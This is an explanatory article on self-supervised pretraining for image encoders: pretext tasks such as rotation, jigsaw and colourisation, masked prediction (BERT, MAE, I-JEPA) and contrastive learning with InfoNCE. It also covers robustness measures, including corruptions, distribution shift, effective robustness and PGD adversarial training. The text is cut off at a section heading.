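# Self-supervised pretraining and robustness: pretext tasks, contrastive learning and what they do for downstream models

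## Reusing features learned from unlabelled data, and what it means for them to be robust

Self-supervised pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The training signal comes from the data itself. For instance, an engineer hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. Filling in images is rarely the goal, so engineers keep the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called its features. They reuse the encoder for the task they care about, called the downstream task, such as telling diseased retinas from healthy ones. In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta trained an encoder that maps an image to 4,096 numbers, then left it unchanged while they used its features to classify images and to detect and outline objects.

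A model built on a pretrained encoder inherits what the encoder learned, including its faults. It may be accurate on clean test images and still fail on images that are blurred, come from another hospital, or have been altered by an attacker. Researchers have compared how encoders trained with and without labels handle all three kinds of images, and their findings conflict.

### Why labels are scarce

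A label is a person's answer for one example, and giving it takes time. *What's the Point*, a 2015 paper on image annotation, puts the time to note which of twenty kinds of object appear in a photograph at 20 seconds, and the time to trace every such object at about 240. Medical labels also need an expert. For *Learned representation-guided diffusion models for large-image generation* (2023), a pathologist needed 5 to 10 seconds to describe one small patch of a tissue slide. The collection of breast cancer slides has 15 million patches, so describing them all at the slower rate would take roughly 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work. Meanwhile, images accumulate without anyone labelling them. *Foundation models in ophthalmology* (Chia, Antaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single London eye hospital trust acquired almost 1.5 million in 2022.

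The older way to deal with a shortage of labels is supervised pretraining, which trains an encoder to predict the existing labels of another dataset and then reuses the encoder. That dataset is usually ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?* (El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues, 2021) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. The photographs may look nothing like the images in the downstream task, and a network that learns only to distinguish 1,000 categories can discard information that doesn't help with them, even if a later task needs it.

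### From pretraining to a working classifier

The encoder is a function *f* that maps an input *x* to its feature vector *f*(*x*). Pretraining sets the weights of *f* before any labels are used, either through a pretext task (an artificial prediction task such as estimating how far an image has been rotated) or through contrastive learning, which compares altered copies of inputs.

The simplest way to use the learned features is a linear probe. The engineer freezes *f* and trains a linear classifier on its features. The classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the features and picks the class with the highest score. This works well only if flat boundaries in feature space can separate the classes, so researchers use the probe's accuracy to measure the quality of the features. Fine-tuning also adds a classifier but trains all the weights of *f* on the downstream task, which can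 make the features better or worse. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, list the usual settings: pretraining and fine-tuning on the same dataset, moving from a large dataset to a smaller one, and fine-tuning on the few labelled examples in a dataset. Some users skip further training and compare feature vectors directly.

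Zebrafish embryos suit self-supervised pretraining because they are easy to photograph under a microscope, but only experts can label the images. In *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation*, Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues (2026) sorted such images into ten classes: normal, dead, unclear, and seven abnormalities caused by chemical interference with development. They pretrained an encoder on 135,484 unlabelled images. A linear probe fitted with all the labels then classified 86.4% of the test embryos correctly, compared with 87.1% for a published, fully supervised model. Pretraining helped more when labels were scarce. With 5% of the labels, covering about 168 embryos, the fine-tuned encoder averaged 70.2%, compared with 45.7% for the same network trained from scratch. With all the labels, the two were about equally accurate.

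### Three sources of unlabelled data

The zebrafish encoder learned from the same images that the classifier later trained on, but without their labels. El-Nouby and colleagues did the same with much smaller datasets, including one of cars. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) applies the idea to data with many wrong labels, so that the encoder learns its features before the errors can affect it. Pretraining on the downstream task's own training inputs requires no extra data, but those inputs contain no information about conditions that the task's data lack. If this pretraining makes a model more robust to new conditions, the improvement must come from the training method.

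Another source of unlabelled data is the shifted domain where the model will be used. Suppose a developer has labelled photographs but needs a classifier for sketches. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) pretrain on photographs and sketches together, without labels, and then fine-tune on the labelled photographs alone. The encoder is trained on target data, meaning data from the distribution on which the finished model will run, but never on labels for the sketches. This approach requires the developer to know in advance where the model will be used and to be able to collect data there.

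The third source is a large general collection, gathered with no particular task in mind. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and used an automatic procedure to select 1,689 million that would cover visual concepts evenly. ImageNet without its labels serves the same purpose on a smaller scale. Very large collections make results harder to interpret. An encoder pretrained on a billion images may handle sketches well because it learned something general or because it saw many sketches.

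Developers often combine sources of pretraining data. In *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) pretrained on ImageNet and then on 1.6 million retinal images, before fine-tuning on labelled cases of disease. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) took language models pretrained on general text and continued pretraining them on text from a field such as biomedicine. Pretraining on the task's own unlabelled text improved performance further. *Pre-train to Gain* also reports that combining general and in-domain pretraining works better than using either alone.

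In the zebrafish study, pretraining on ImageNet first made little difference to the linear probe when encoders made the same number of passes over the embryo images. After 200 passes, the encoder pretrained on ImageNet scored 83.0%, and one trained from scratch scored 82.7%. The study looks like an exception because training on embryos alone gave 86.4%, but that run made 800 passes.

### Kinds of robustness

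Papers use the word "robust" for several properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Common corruptions are non-malicious damage to an input, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. The standard test comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applied 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation images. The test measures average performance on corruptions chosen independently of the model being tested.

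Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Corruptions are technically one kind, but here the term mostly means shifts that arise without anyone editing an image, such as those caused by a new camera or a new way of collecting photographs. Even faithfully repeating the way a dataset was made can produce a shift. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a rebuilt version of ImageNet's test set, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), although people do about equally well on both sets. It is useful to keep corruptions and natural shifts apart because *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models and found that resistance to artificial damage often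 carried over little or not at all to natural shifts.

A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. The zebrafish images came from two microscopes, and the encoder's features grouped them first by microscope and then by the state of the embryo. This need not be harmful, but if most of the dead embryos had come from one microscope, a classifier could have learned to recognise the microscope instead of the state of the embryo, and would have failed in the next laboratory. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of eye imaging, warns that an encoder that transfers efficiently can transfer a particular device's bias just as efficiently.

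Training data can also be flawed, even when the test data is clean. The usual flaw is wrong labels. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) keep each label with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise draw a new one at random from all the classes, so that at *s* = 1 the labels carry no information. The images can be flawed too. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) describes experiments that distort a whole dataset in one fixed way, for example by cutting every image into patches and shuffling them in the same order. Some runs distort the pretraining data and others the downstream data, and the results depend on which is distorted.

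### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed bound, to make a model err. A common bound for images lets each colour value change by at most *ε* = 8/255, or eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. The attacker tailors the change to the model to look for the worst case, whereas corruption tests measure the average case.

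The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here *θ* stands for the network's weights, *x* for an input drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, *y* for its label, *δ* for the change to the input, and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In the inner part, an attacker looks for the permitted change that increases the loss most. In the outer part, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average.

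Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack often starts from a random point within the bound. It computes how the loss would respond to each pixel value, moves every value a small fixed step *α* in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the bound. Then it repeats:

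$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

where Π is the pulling back. Hendrycks and colleagues used 10 steps during training and 20 or 100 for testing. Under this attack their ordinarily trained classifier fell from 94.8% to 0.0%, while one with adversarial training scored 84.2% on clean images and 44.8% under attack.

The 44.8% is a robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on adversarial examples of a stated size made by a stated attack. A stronger attack can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that gradient-based attacks would not find much worse examples than PGD does, but their experiments could not rule out that isolated ones exist. The formula also contains the label *y*, so adversarial training during label-free pretraining needs a different loss.

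### Three ways to keep score

Suppose a model's accuracy is acc₁ on ordinary test data and acc₂ on corrupted, shifted or attacked data. One can report acc₂ as it stands, the absolute accuracy under shift. One can report the relative drop, the share of ordinary accuracy that the model lost, (acc₁ − acc₂)/acc₁, which is the measure in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* Or one can ask whether acc₂ is higher than a model of that ordinary accuracy would be expected to reach. Taori and colleagues call this last quantity effective robustness:

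$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_2-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

To get the baseline *β*, they plot many standard models' accuracy under shift against their ordinary accuracy, rescale both axes with the function ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fit a line. A model on the line has *ρ* = 0, meaning that its accuracy under shift is what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

The three scores can disagree, as in this example with invented numbers:

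| Invented example | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Relative drop | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 63% | 10% | 58% | +5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 72% | 20% | 75% | −3 points |

Model A's accuracy drops less under shift, but model B classifies more of the shifted inputs correctly. B is the better choice for deployment on shifted data, though A is more worth studying for training methods that protect against shift. A small drop alone is weak evidence of robustness, since a classifier that guesses at random is equally accurate under any corruption.

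Real models have shown the same split. Between AlexNet, an early deep network, and the later ResNet-50, errors on corrupted images fell by about a quarter on Hendrycks and Dietterich's scale, but the extra error caused by corruption hardly changed. Effective robustness can mislead too, because it can rise while both accuracies fall. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether an intervention raises acc₂ compared with the same model without it.

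Comparing encoders pretrained on different data is harder still, because it is unclear which test set counts as ordinary. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ranking largely reversed when a YFCC test replaced it. They propose predicting accuracy under shift from accuracy on both ordinary tests, which removes much of the apparent advantage.

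Researchers who have compared the robustness of features learned with and without labels tend towards one of four views. Some think features learned without labels are more robust, because the encoder hasn't been trained to keep only what distinguishes a fixed list of categories. Others find that contrastive training makes features more fragile, especially under adversarial attack. A third group thinks the variety and amount of data and the size of the model matter more than the absence of labels. A fourth thinks models must be trained on adversarial examples to resist attack, whether or not the pretraining used labels.

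## Pretext tasks: learning by predicting a hidden or altered part of the input

A pretext task turns an unlabelled input into a prediction problem. A program hides or alters part of the input, and the network predicts the missing part or identifies the change. The loss compares this prediction with the correct answer, which the program has saved.

Pretraining on a pretext task works only if the network has to learn useful features to find the answer, and often it doesn't have to. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as an easily learned feature that predicts the pretext answer and lets the network stop learning. A shortcut can harm the encoder before any human labels are used, even if it doesn't correlate with them. Much of the research on pretext tasks has focused on finding and blocking shortcuts.

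### Patches, puzzles, colours and holes

Relative patch position is the oldest task described here. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut one square patch from a photograph and a second from one of the eight positions around it. Given only the two patches, the network assigned a probability to each position. The loss was the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct position. To place the patches, the encoder has to recognise objects and their parts, such as an animal's ear and the muzzle below it. The encoder processed each patch separately and only the last layers combined the two, so most of the recognition happened in computing each patch's features.

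A network can predict the relative position of some patches without recognising what they show. A line or texture may continue from one patch into the next, so Doersch and colleagues left a gap of half a patch's width and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. The network still learned to use chromatic aberration. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras the green part of the image comes out slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. The network could use the separation between green and magenta (red and blue together) to work out where each patch lay relative to the lens, and then compare the two locations to get the patches' relative position.

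To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict each patch's absolute coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always predicting the centre. They blocked the shortcut by replacing two of the three colour channels with noise, or by shifting green and magenta towards grey. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) instead used chroma blurring, which blends a coloured fringe into the colour of the object beside it. Pretraining with two channels dropped raised the object detection score on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs, from 39.8% to 46.3%, compared with 54.2% for pretraining with ImageNet labels.

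The jigsaw task uses more of the image at once. Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut each image into a three-by-three grid, shuffled the tiles and trained a network to identify the permutation. Nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders, so they used a fixed list of up to 1,000 and treated each as a class, again with cross-entropy. The encoder must learn what the parts of an object look like and how they fit together. Every image appeared in about 69 puzzles, because with only one puzzle per image the network could tie a tile's appearance to a fixed position.

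Edges that continue across tiles, similar brightness in neighbouring tiles and chromatic aberration can all solve the puzzle too. Noroozi and Favaro left random gaps between tiles, gave every tile the same average brightness and contrast, and shifted the colour channels slightly. They then removed one precaution at a time:

| Precautions during pretraining | Puzzles solved | Object detection score |
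|---|---|---|
| All three | 88% | 52.6% |
| No gaps between tiles | 98% | 47.7% |
| No brightness and contrast correction | 90% | 43.5% |
| No colour shifting | 89% | 51.1% |

Every removal improved the network's accuracy on the puzzles but made its features worse for object detection, so accuracy on a pretext task is a poor measure of encoder quality. Making the task harder doesn't always improve the features. With only six permutations, the network solved 99% of puzzles and scored 49.7% on detection. With 1,000 very different permutations, it solved 71% and scored 53.2%. With 1,000 similar permutations, it solved 54% and its detection score fell to 50.2%, because some puzzles no longer had a clear answer.

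In colourisation, the program hides the colours of a photograph and the network predicts them from the lightness of each pixel. The obvious loss, squared error, works badly because an apple may be red, green or yellow, and the prediction with the smallest expected error is a dull average. Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, therefore divided the possible colours into 313 bins and had the network predict a probability for each bin at each pixel:

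$$L=-\sum_{h,w} v(Z_{h,w})\sum_{q=1}^{313} Z_{h,w,q}\,\log \hat{Z}_{h,w,q}$$

Here *Z* is the true colour at row *h* and column *w*, expressed as weights on the bins, and *Ẑ* is the prediction. The factor *v* gives rare colours more weight. Without it, the dull colours of clouds, pavement and walls would dominate the loss, and a network could achieve a low loss by predicting little else. To colour a ladybird red, the encoder must recognise it, but the texture of grass alone suggests green, so colourisation rewards recognising textures as well as objects.

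Inpainting hides a whole region and asks for its pixels. Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Context Encoders*, trained an encoder on the damaged image and a decoder, a second network that turns features back into pixels, to fill the hole. With *M* equal to 1 inside the hole and 0 elsewhere, and *F* standing for the encoder and decoder together, the loss is

$$L_{\text{rec}}(x)=\left\lVert M\odot\left(x-F((1-M)\odot x)\right)\right\rVert_2$$

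where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so only errors inside the hole count. The hole is too large to fill by extending nearby texture, and the encoder has to represent what the scene contains. This loss also favours an average of the plausible answers, which looks blurred. Pathak and colleagues sharpened the pictures by training another network to distinguish real images from filled ones and penalising fills that it detected. They left this extra loss out when pretraining encoders for other tasks, because training became unstable.

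A network that learns by filling a hole in an image gains little from chromatic aberration, but it can come to rely on the hole's edge. When the hole was always a square in the centre, the encoder learned low-level features tied to that edge, which ordinary images don't have. Holes of random shape and position, covering up to a quarter of the image, gave much better features.

### Rotation prediction

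Rotation prediction needs no patches, decoder or colour bins. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, made four copies of each image, turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The network received each copy separately and assigned probabilities to the four angles. Writing *R_r*(*x*) for the image *x* turned by angle *r*, the loss averages four cross-entropies:

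$$L_{\text{rot}}(x;\theta)=-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r\in\{0^\circ,90^\circ,180^\circ,270^\circ\}}\log p_\theta\left(r\mid R_r(x)\right)$$

Suppose the network's probabilities for the correct angle are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 for the four copies. The four terms are 0.11, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.51, and the loss is their average, 0.30. A network that always gives each angle a probability of one quarter has a loss of log 4, or 1.39.

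To do better, the network must find the main object, recognise its type and compare its orientation with how such objects usually appear in photographs. Texture alone is rarely enough. Stripes may be enough to classify a zebra, for example, but an upside-down zebra has them too, so the network needs the animal's shape to predict its orientation. Hendrycks and colleagues, who give this example, expected learning about shape to help with robustness, since a classifier that relies on texture may work only under ideal conditions.

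Using right angles prevents one kind of shortcut, because a program can turn an image by 90° just by rearranging its pixels, whereas resizing or stretching leaves detectable traces. Photographers usually hold the camera upright, so the rotation is normally identifiable, though not in a picture of a ball. When Gidaris and colleagues used eight angles instead of four, the accuracy of a classifier built on the features fell from 89.1% to 88.5%.

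Those figures come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In another test on this dataset, Gidaris and colleagues froze the first two blocks of a network pretrained on rotation and trained a third block with labels. The network reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same architecture trained with labels throughout and 72.5% when the frozen blocks had random weights. Accuracy also depends heavily on which layer supplies the features. In a four-block network, features from the second block gave 89.1% and those from the last only 61.7%, probably because the later layers had specialised in recognising rotation.

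Text and watermarks can still reveal an image's orientation. To measure how much harm a shortcut can do, Minderer and colleagues drew a small arrow in a corner of every CIFAR-10 image before pretraining on rotation. A linear classifier on the resulting features reached 17.8% accuracy, compared with 81.8% after pretraining on clean images and 10% for guessing. They then placed a small network, called a lens, in front of the encoder. The lens alters each image to make the pretext task harder, and a penalty on the size of the changes keeps it from destroying the image. It learned to erase the arrow, and accuracy recovered to 76.8%.

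On ImageNet photographs, which had no planted arrow, the lens raised linear-probe accuracy from 46.6% to 48.6% for rotation and from 37.2% to 40.9% for the jigsaw task. It also made classifiers rely more on shape in images whose shape and texture indicate different classes. Minderer and colleagues combine features computed with and without the lens, because features that make the pretext task easy, such as a dog's eyes, may also matter downstream.

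### An early test of robustness

Most of this early work measured how useful the features were on ordinary test images. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether rotation prediction made classifiers more robust. They attached a second output to a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it to predict rotation alongside the usual classes. For the experiment with adversarial training, the loss on an attacked image *x*′ was

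$$L(\theta,x',y)+0.5\,L_{\text{rot}}(x';\theta)$$

The experiments on corrupted images and wrong labels also gave rotation a weight of 0.5, but without the attack. The results were:

| CIFAR-10 experiment | Measure | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, bound 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD attack | 44.8% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial training, bound 8/255 | Accuracy on clean images | 84.2% | 83.5% |
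| Common corruptions | Mean accuracy on corrupted images | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Common corruptions | Accuracy on clean images | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| Wrong training labels | Mean error on clean test images | 27.4% | 21.8% |

Adding rotation prediction raised the classifier's accuracy on corrupted images and also reduced the share of its clean accuracy lost to corruption, from 24% to 19%. Accuracy rose by more than 11 points on images with Gaussian noise or frosted-glass distortion, and fell slightly for only one of the 19 corruptions, JPEG compression.

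Only the experiment with wrong labels used rotation for pretraining. The network trained on rotation alone for 100 passes over the images, then on the combined loss for 40. The errors in the table are averages over eleven levels of label corruption, from none to total. Pretraining lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when all the labels were correct, but it helped in every test with more than 20% label corruption. In the other two experiments, the network had correct labels from the start, so they are evidence that a rotation loss can make supervised training more robust, but not that features learned without labels are robust.

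Hendrycks and colleagues measured accuracy under attack using PGD and an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients. AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks that later became standard, did not exist yet, and testing with it could change both accuracies and the gap between them. Rotation prediction added 5.6 points to accuracy under attack with standard adversarial training, but only 1.2 with TRADES, a stronger version of that training.

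### Masked prediction in text and images

Tasks such as rotation and jigsaw puzzles are still used for medical images, and *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) lists several variants. But someone has to design each task by hand, and *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) argues that this scales poorly to new kinds of images and to large transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Masking takes less design because the program deletes a random part of the input and the network restores it.

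The approach first succeeded on a large scale with text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) chose 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage and trained a transformer to predict them from the words on both sides, using a cross-entropy loss over a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. They replaced most of the chosen tokens with a special marker so that the network could not simply copy them. That marker never appears in downstream tasks, so to reduce the mismatch between pretraining and use, they inserted it for only 80% of the chosen tokens, replaced 10% with random tokens and left 10% unchanged. The network must predict the original token in all three cases.

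Images are more repetitive than text. A missing patch of sky looks like the sky next to it, and the network can often fill it in by extending nearby lines and textures. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, made this harder by hiding 75% of the image. Their method, MAE for short, divides an image into 196 patches and removes 147 at random. The encoder processes only the 49 that remain. A small decoder then receives their features, together with a placeholder and a position for every missing patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the squared error averaged over the set *M* of hidden patches:

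$$L_{\text{MAE}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert \hat{x}_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

where *x_i* holds the pixels of patch *i* and *x̂_i* the prediction. The encoder has to infer objects and scenes from scattered fragments.

The amount and pattern of masking both affected the features. On ImageNet, the linear probe scored 73.5% with 75% of patches masked and as low as 54.6% with less masking. Keeping one patch in every block of four, so that each hidden patch had a visible neighbour, lowered the score to 66.0%, although 75% of patches were still hidden. Feeding placeholders to the encoder lowered it to 59.6%. He and colleagues attribute this drop to a mismatch that Devlin and colleagues had found in text, because the encoder sees placeholders during pretraining but not in use. Leaving the placeholders out also cut the computation to less than a third.

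### Predicting features instead of pixels

Reconstructing pixels forces a network to account for detail that may not matter, such as the exact grain of a noisy scan. I-JEPA, a method from 2023 whose name stands for image-based joint-embedding predictive architecture, also hides parts of an image but predicts their features. Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues (2026), in *Pretext Matters*, describe how it works. An encoder processes a visible region of the image. From the resulting features, a second network, the predictor, predicts the features of the hidden blocks. The correct answers come from a teacher, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slowly moving average of the encoder's own. With *g* for the predictor, *f_θ* for the encoder and *f_ξ* for the teacher, the method can be written as

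$$L=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\left\lVert g\left(f_\theta(x_{\text{vis}}),i\right)-f_\xi(x)_i\right\rVert^2,\qquad \xi\leftarrow m\,\xi+(1-m)\,\theta$$

where *x*_vis is the visible region and *m* is a number slightly below 1. Training adjusts only the encoder and the predictor, and the teacher follows.

In MAE the targets are fixed pixels, while in I-JEPA they come from a teacher network that changes during training. If the teacher's features leave out unpredictable noise, the predictor doesn't have to reproduce it. But training can also collapse, meaning that the encoder and the teacher give the same vector for every input, which makes the loss zero and the features useless. I-JEPA relies on the slowly changing teacher and the separate predictor to prevent this. *Contrastive Joint-Embedding Prediction for Representation Learning in Structural MRI* (2026) adds a contrastive loss, which requires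 different brain scans to have different features.

On clean ImageNet images, predicting features gives better results than predicting pixels when the encoder is frozen. *ViTAMINS Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers with Synthetic Hard Negatives* (Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues, 2026) lists linear-probe accuracies of 72.9% for I-JEPA, which predicts features, and 68.0% for MAE, which predicts pixels. The transformers were the same size, although MAE trained for more than twice as many passes over the data. A linear probe probably understates the value of MAE, because its features improve a great deal when all the weights can change. For a larger transformer, He and colleagues report 73.5% with a probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 82.5% for training from scratch.

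Evidence on new kinds of data is thinner. Ivezić and colleagues pretrained small transformers on 4.7 million ultrasound frames and, separately, on more than 5 million patches of tissue slides. They compared MAE, I-JEPA and the training method of DINOv3, which mainly matches the features of different crops of an image. After freezing the encoders, they trained classifiers for eight ultrasound tasks and five tissue tasks. Their main score, AUROC, is, for a two-class task, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is chance. Six of the thirteen tasks show the pattern:

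| Task | MAE | I-JEPA | DINOv3 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty liver (ultrasound) | 65.9% | 98.7% | 86.7% |
| Gallbladder lesions (ultrasound) | 66.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| Breast tumours (ultrasound) | 76.6% | 76.8% | 77.9% |
| Lung cancer type (tissue, first dataset) | 77.1% | 54.8% | 91.4% |
| Ovarian cancer subtype (tissue) | 73.5% | 55.2% | 92.0% |
| Prostate cancer grade (tissue) | 81.9% | 64.0% | 87.0% |

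MAE came last on all eight ultrasound tasks, as one would expect if noise misleads a method that reconstructs pixels. On tissue, however, it beat I-JEPA on four of the five tasks. Ivezić and colleagues explain the results by the size of the structures that matter for diagnosis. Fatty liver changes the appearance of a whole organ, and I-JEPA represents large structures well. Cancer subtypes depend on the details of individual cells, which I-JEPA tends to smooth over. Their general advice against pixel reconstruction in medicine therefore fits the ultrasound results better than the tissue results, where predicting features usually worked worse than reconstructing pixels unless the method also matched crops.

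Each method came with its own image alterations and training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretext task. Architecture can also matter more than the task. Marks and colleagues compared 26 pretrained models and attribute most of the performance differences between reconstruction methods and image-comparison methods to the type of network. The medical study also doesn't measure robustness directly. Its test slides came from different collections than its pretraining slides, but there are no matching scores on slides from the pretraining collections, so we can't calculate how much accuracy each encoder lost on the new ones.

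## Contrastive learning and its relatives: learning by matching two views of the same input

I-JEPA predicts the features of one part of an image from another part. A larger group of methods trains a model to produce similar features for two views of the same input. A view is a randomly altered copy, such as a crop with changed colours. Like I-JEPA, these methods can collapse by giving every input the same features, and they differ mainly in how they prevent this. Contrastive learning prevents collapse by also pushing apart the features of different inputs.

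### The InfoNCE loss, step by step

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a contrastive method with few parts. SimCLR takes a batch of *N* photographs and makes two views of each by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. The encoder *f* turns each view *x̃* into features *h* = *f*(*x̃*). A small network *g*, the projection head, maps *h* to a shorter vector *z* = *g*(*h*) of 128 numbers, and the loss compares only these shorter vectors. After pretraining, engineers discard the head and keep the encoder.

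The comparison uses cosine similarity:

$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing the dot product by the vectors' lengths stops the network from lowering the loss simply by making the vectors longer.

Now take one view as the anchor. The other view of the same photograph is the positive, and the views of all the other photographs are the negatives, *K* = 2(*N* − 1) of them. The network has to pick out the positive from the *K* + 1 candidates. To turn similarities into probabilities, the program divides each one by a number *τ*, called the temperature, exponentiates the results and divides each by their sum. This operation is called a softmax. The loss is minus the logarithm of the positive's probability:

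$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(s(z,z^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(s(z,z^{+})/\tau)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(s(z,z^{-}_{k})/\tau)}$$

Each view in the batch serves once as the anchor, and training minimises the average loss over all anchors. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) named this loss InfoNCE and used it on speech, images and text.

Here is an example with one positive, three negatives and invented similarities:

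| Candidate | Similarity to the anchor | Probability at *τ* = 0.5 | Probability at *τ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 49.3% | 88.0% |
| Negative A | 0.6 | 33.1% | 11.9% |
| Negative B | 0.1 | 12.2% | 0.1% |
| Negative C | −0.3 | 5.5% | under 0.01% |
| **Loss** | | 0.71 | 0.13 |

At *τ* = 0.5, the positive contributes exp(0.8/0.5) = 4.95, and the negatives contribute 3.32, 1.22 and 0.55. The sum is 10.04, so the positive's probability is 4.95/10.04 and the loss is 0.71.

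The temperature also changes how strongly training pushes the anchor away from each negative, because the push is proportional to that negative's probability. Negative A gets 65% of the total push at *τ* = 0.5 and 99% at *τ* = 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that most resemble the anchor.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues tried several temperatures on ImageNet. At 0.05, the network picked out the positive 90.5% of the time, but a linear probe on its features scored only 59.7%. At 0.1 the two figures were 87.8% and 64.4%, and at 1 they were 59.1% and 58.0%. As with jigsaw puzzles, the network that was best at the pretext task didn't have the best features. The best temperature also depends on the rest of the method. In *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020) found that a related method worked best at 0.1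 with a linear projection head and at 0.2 with a two-layer one.

### What the loss measures

Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the best possible score for a candidate *x* given an anchor *c* is proportional to *p*(*x*|*c*)/*p*(*x*) if the positive comes from the distribution *p*(*x*|*c*) of views that accompany this anchor and the negatives come from the distribution *p*(*x*) of views in general. This ratio is high when a candidate is much more likely to appear with this anchor than at random. The network can estimate it from content that the two views share and most other photographs lack.

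They also connected the loss to mutual information, a measure of how much one view reveals about the other:

$$I\ \ge\ \log(K+1)-\mathbb{E}[\ell]$$

Many later papers explained contrastive learning as maximising mutual information. But InfoNCE's lower bound on mutual information can never exceed log(*K* + 1), however much information the views share, and better estimates don't seem to yield better features. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) modified InfoNCE to estimate mutual information accurately and found no improvement on downstream tasks.

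Contrastive learning also resembles ordinary classification. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) traces it to earlier methods that treated every training image as its own class and trained a network to recognise which image a view came from. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a loss much like SimCLR's from a supervised objective.

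### Preventing collapse with negatives

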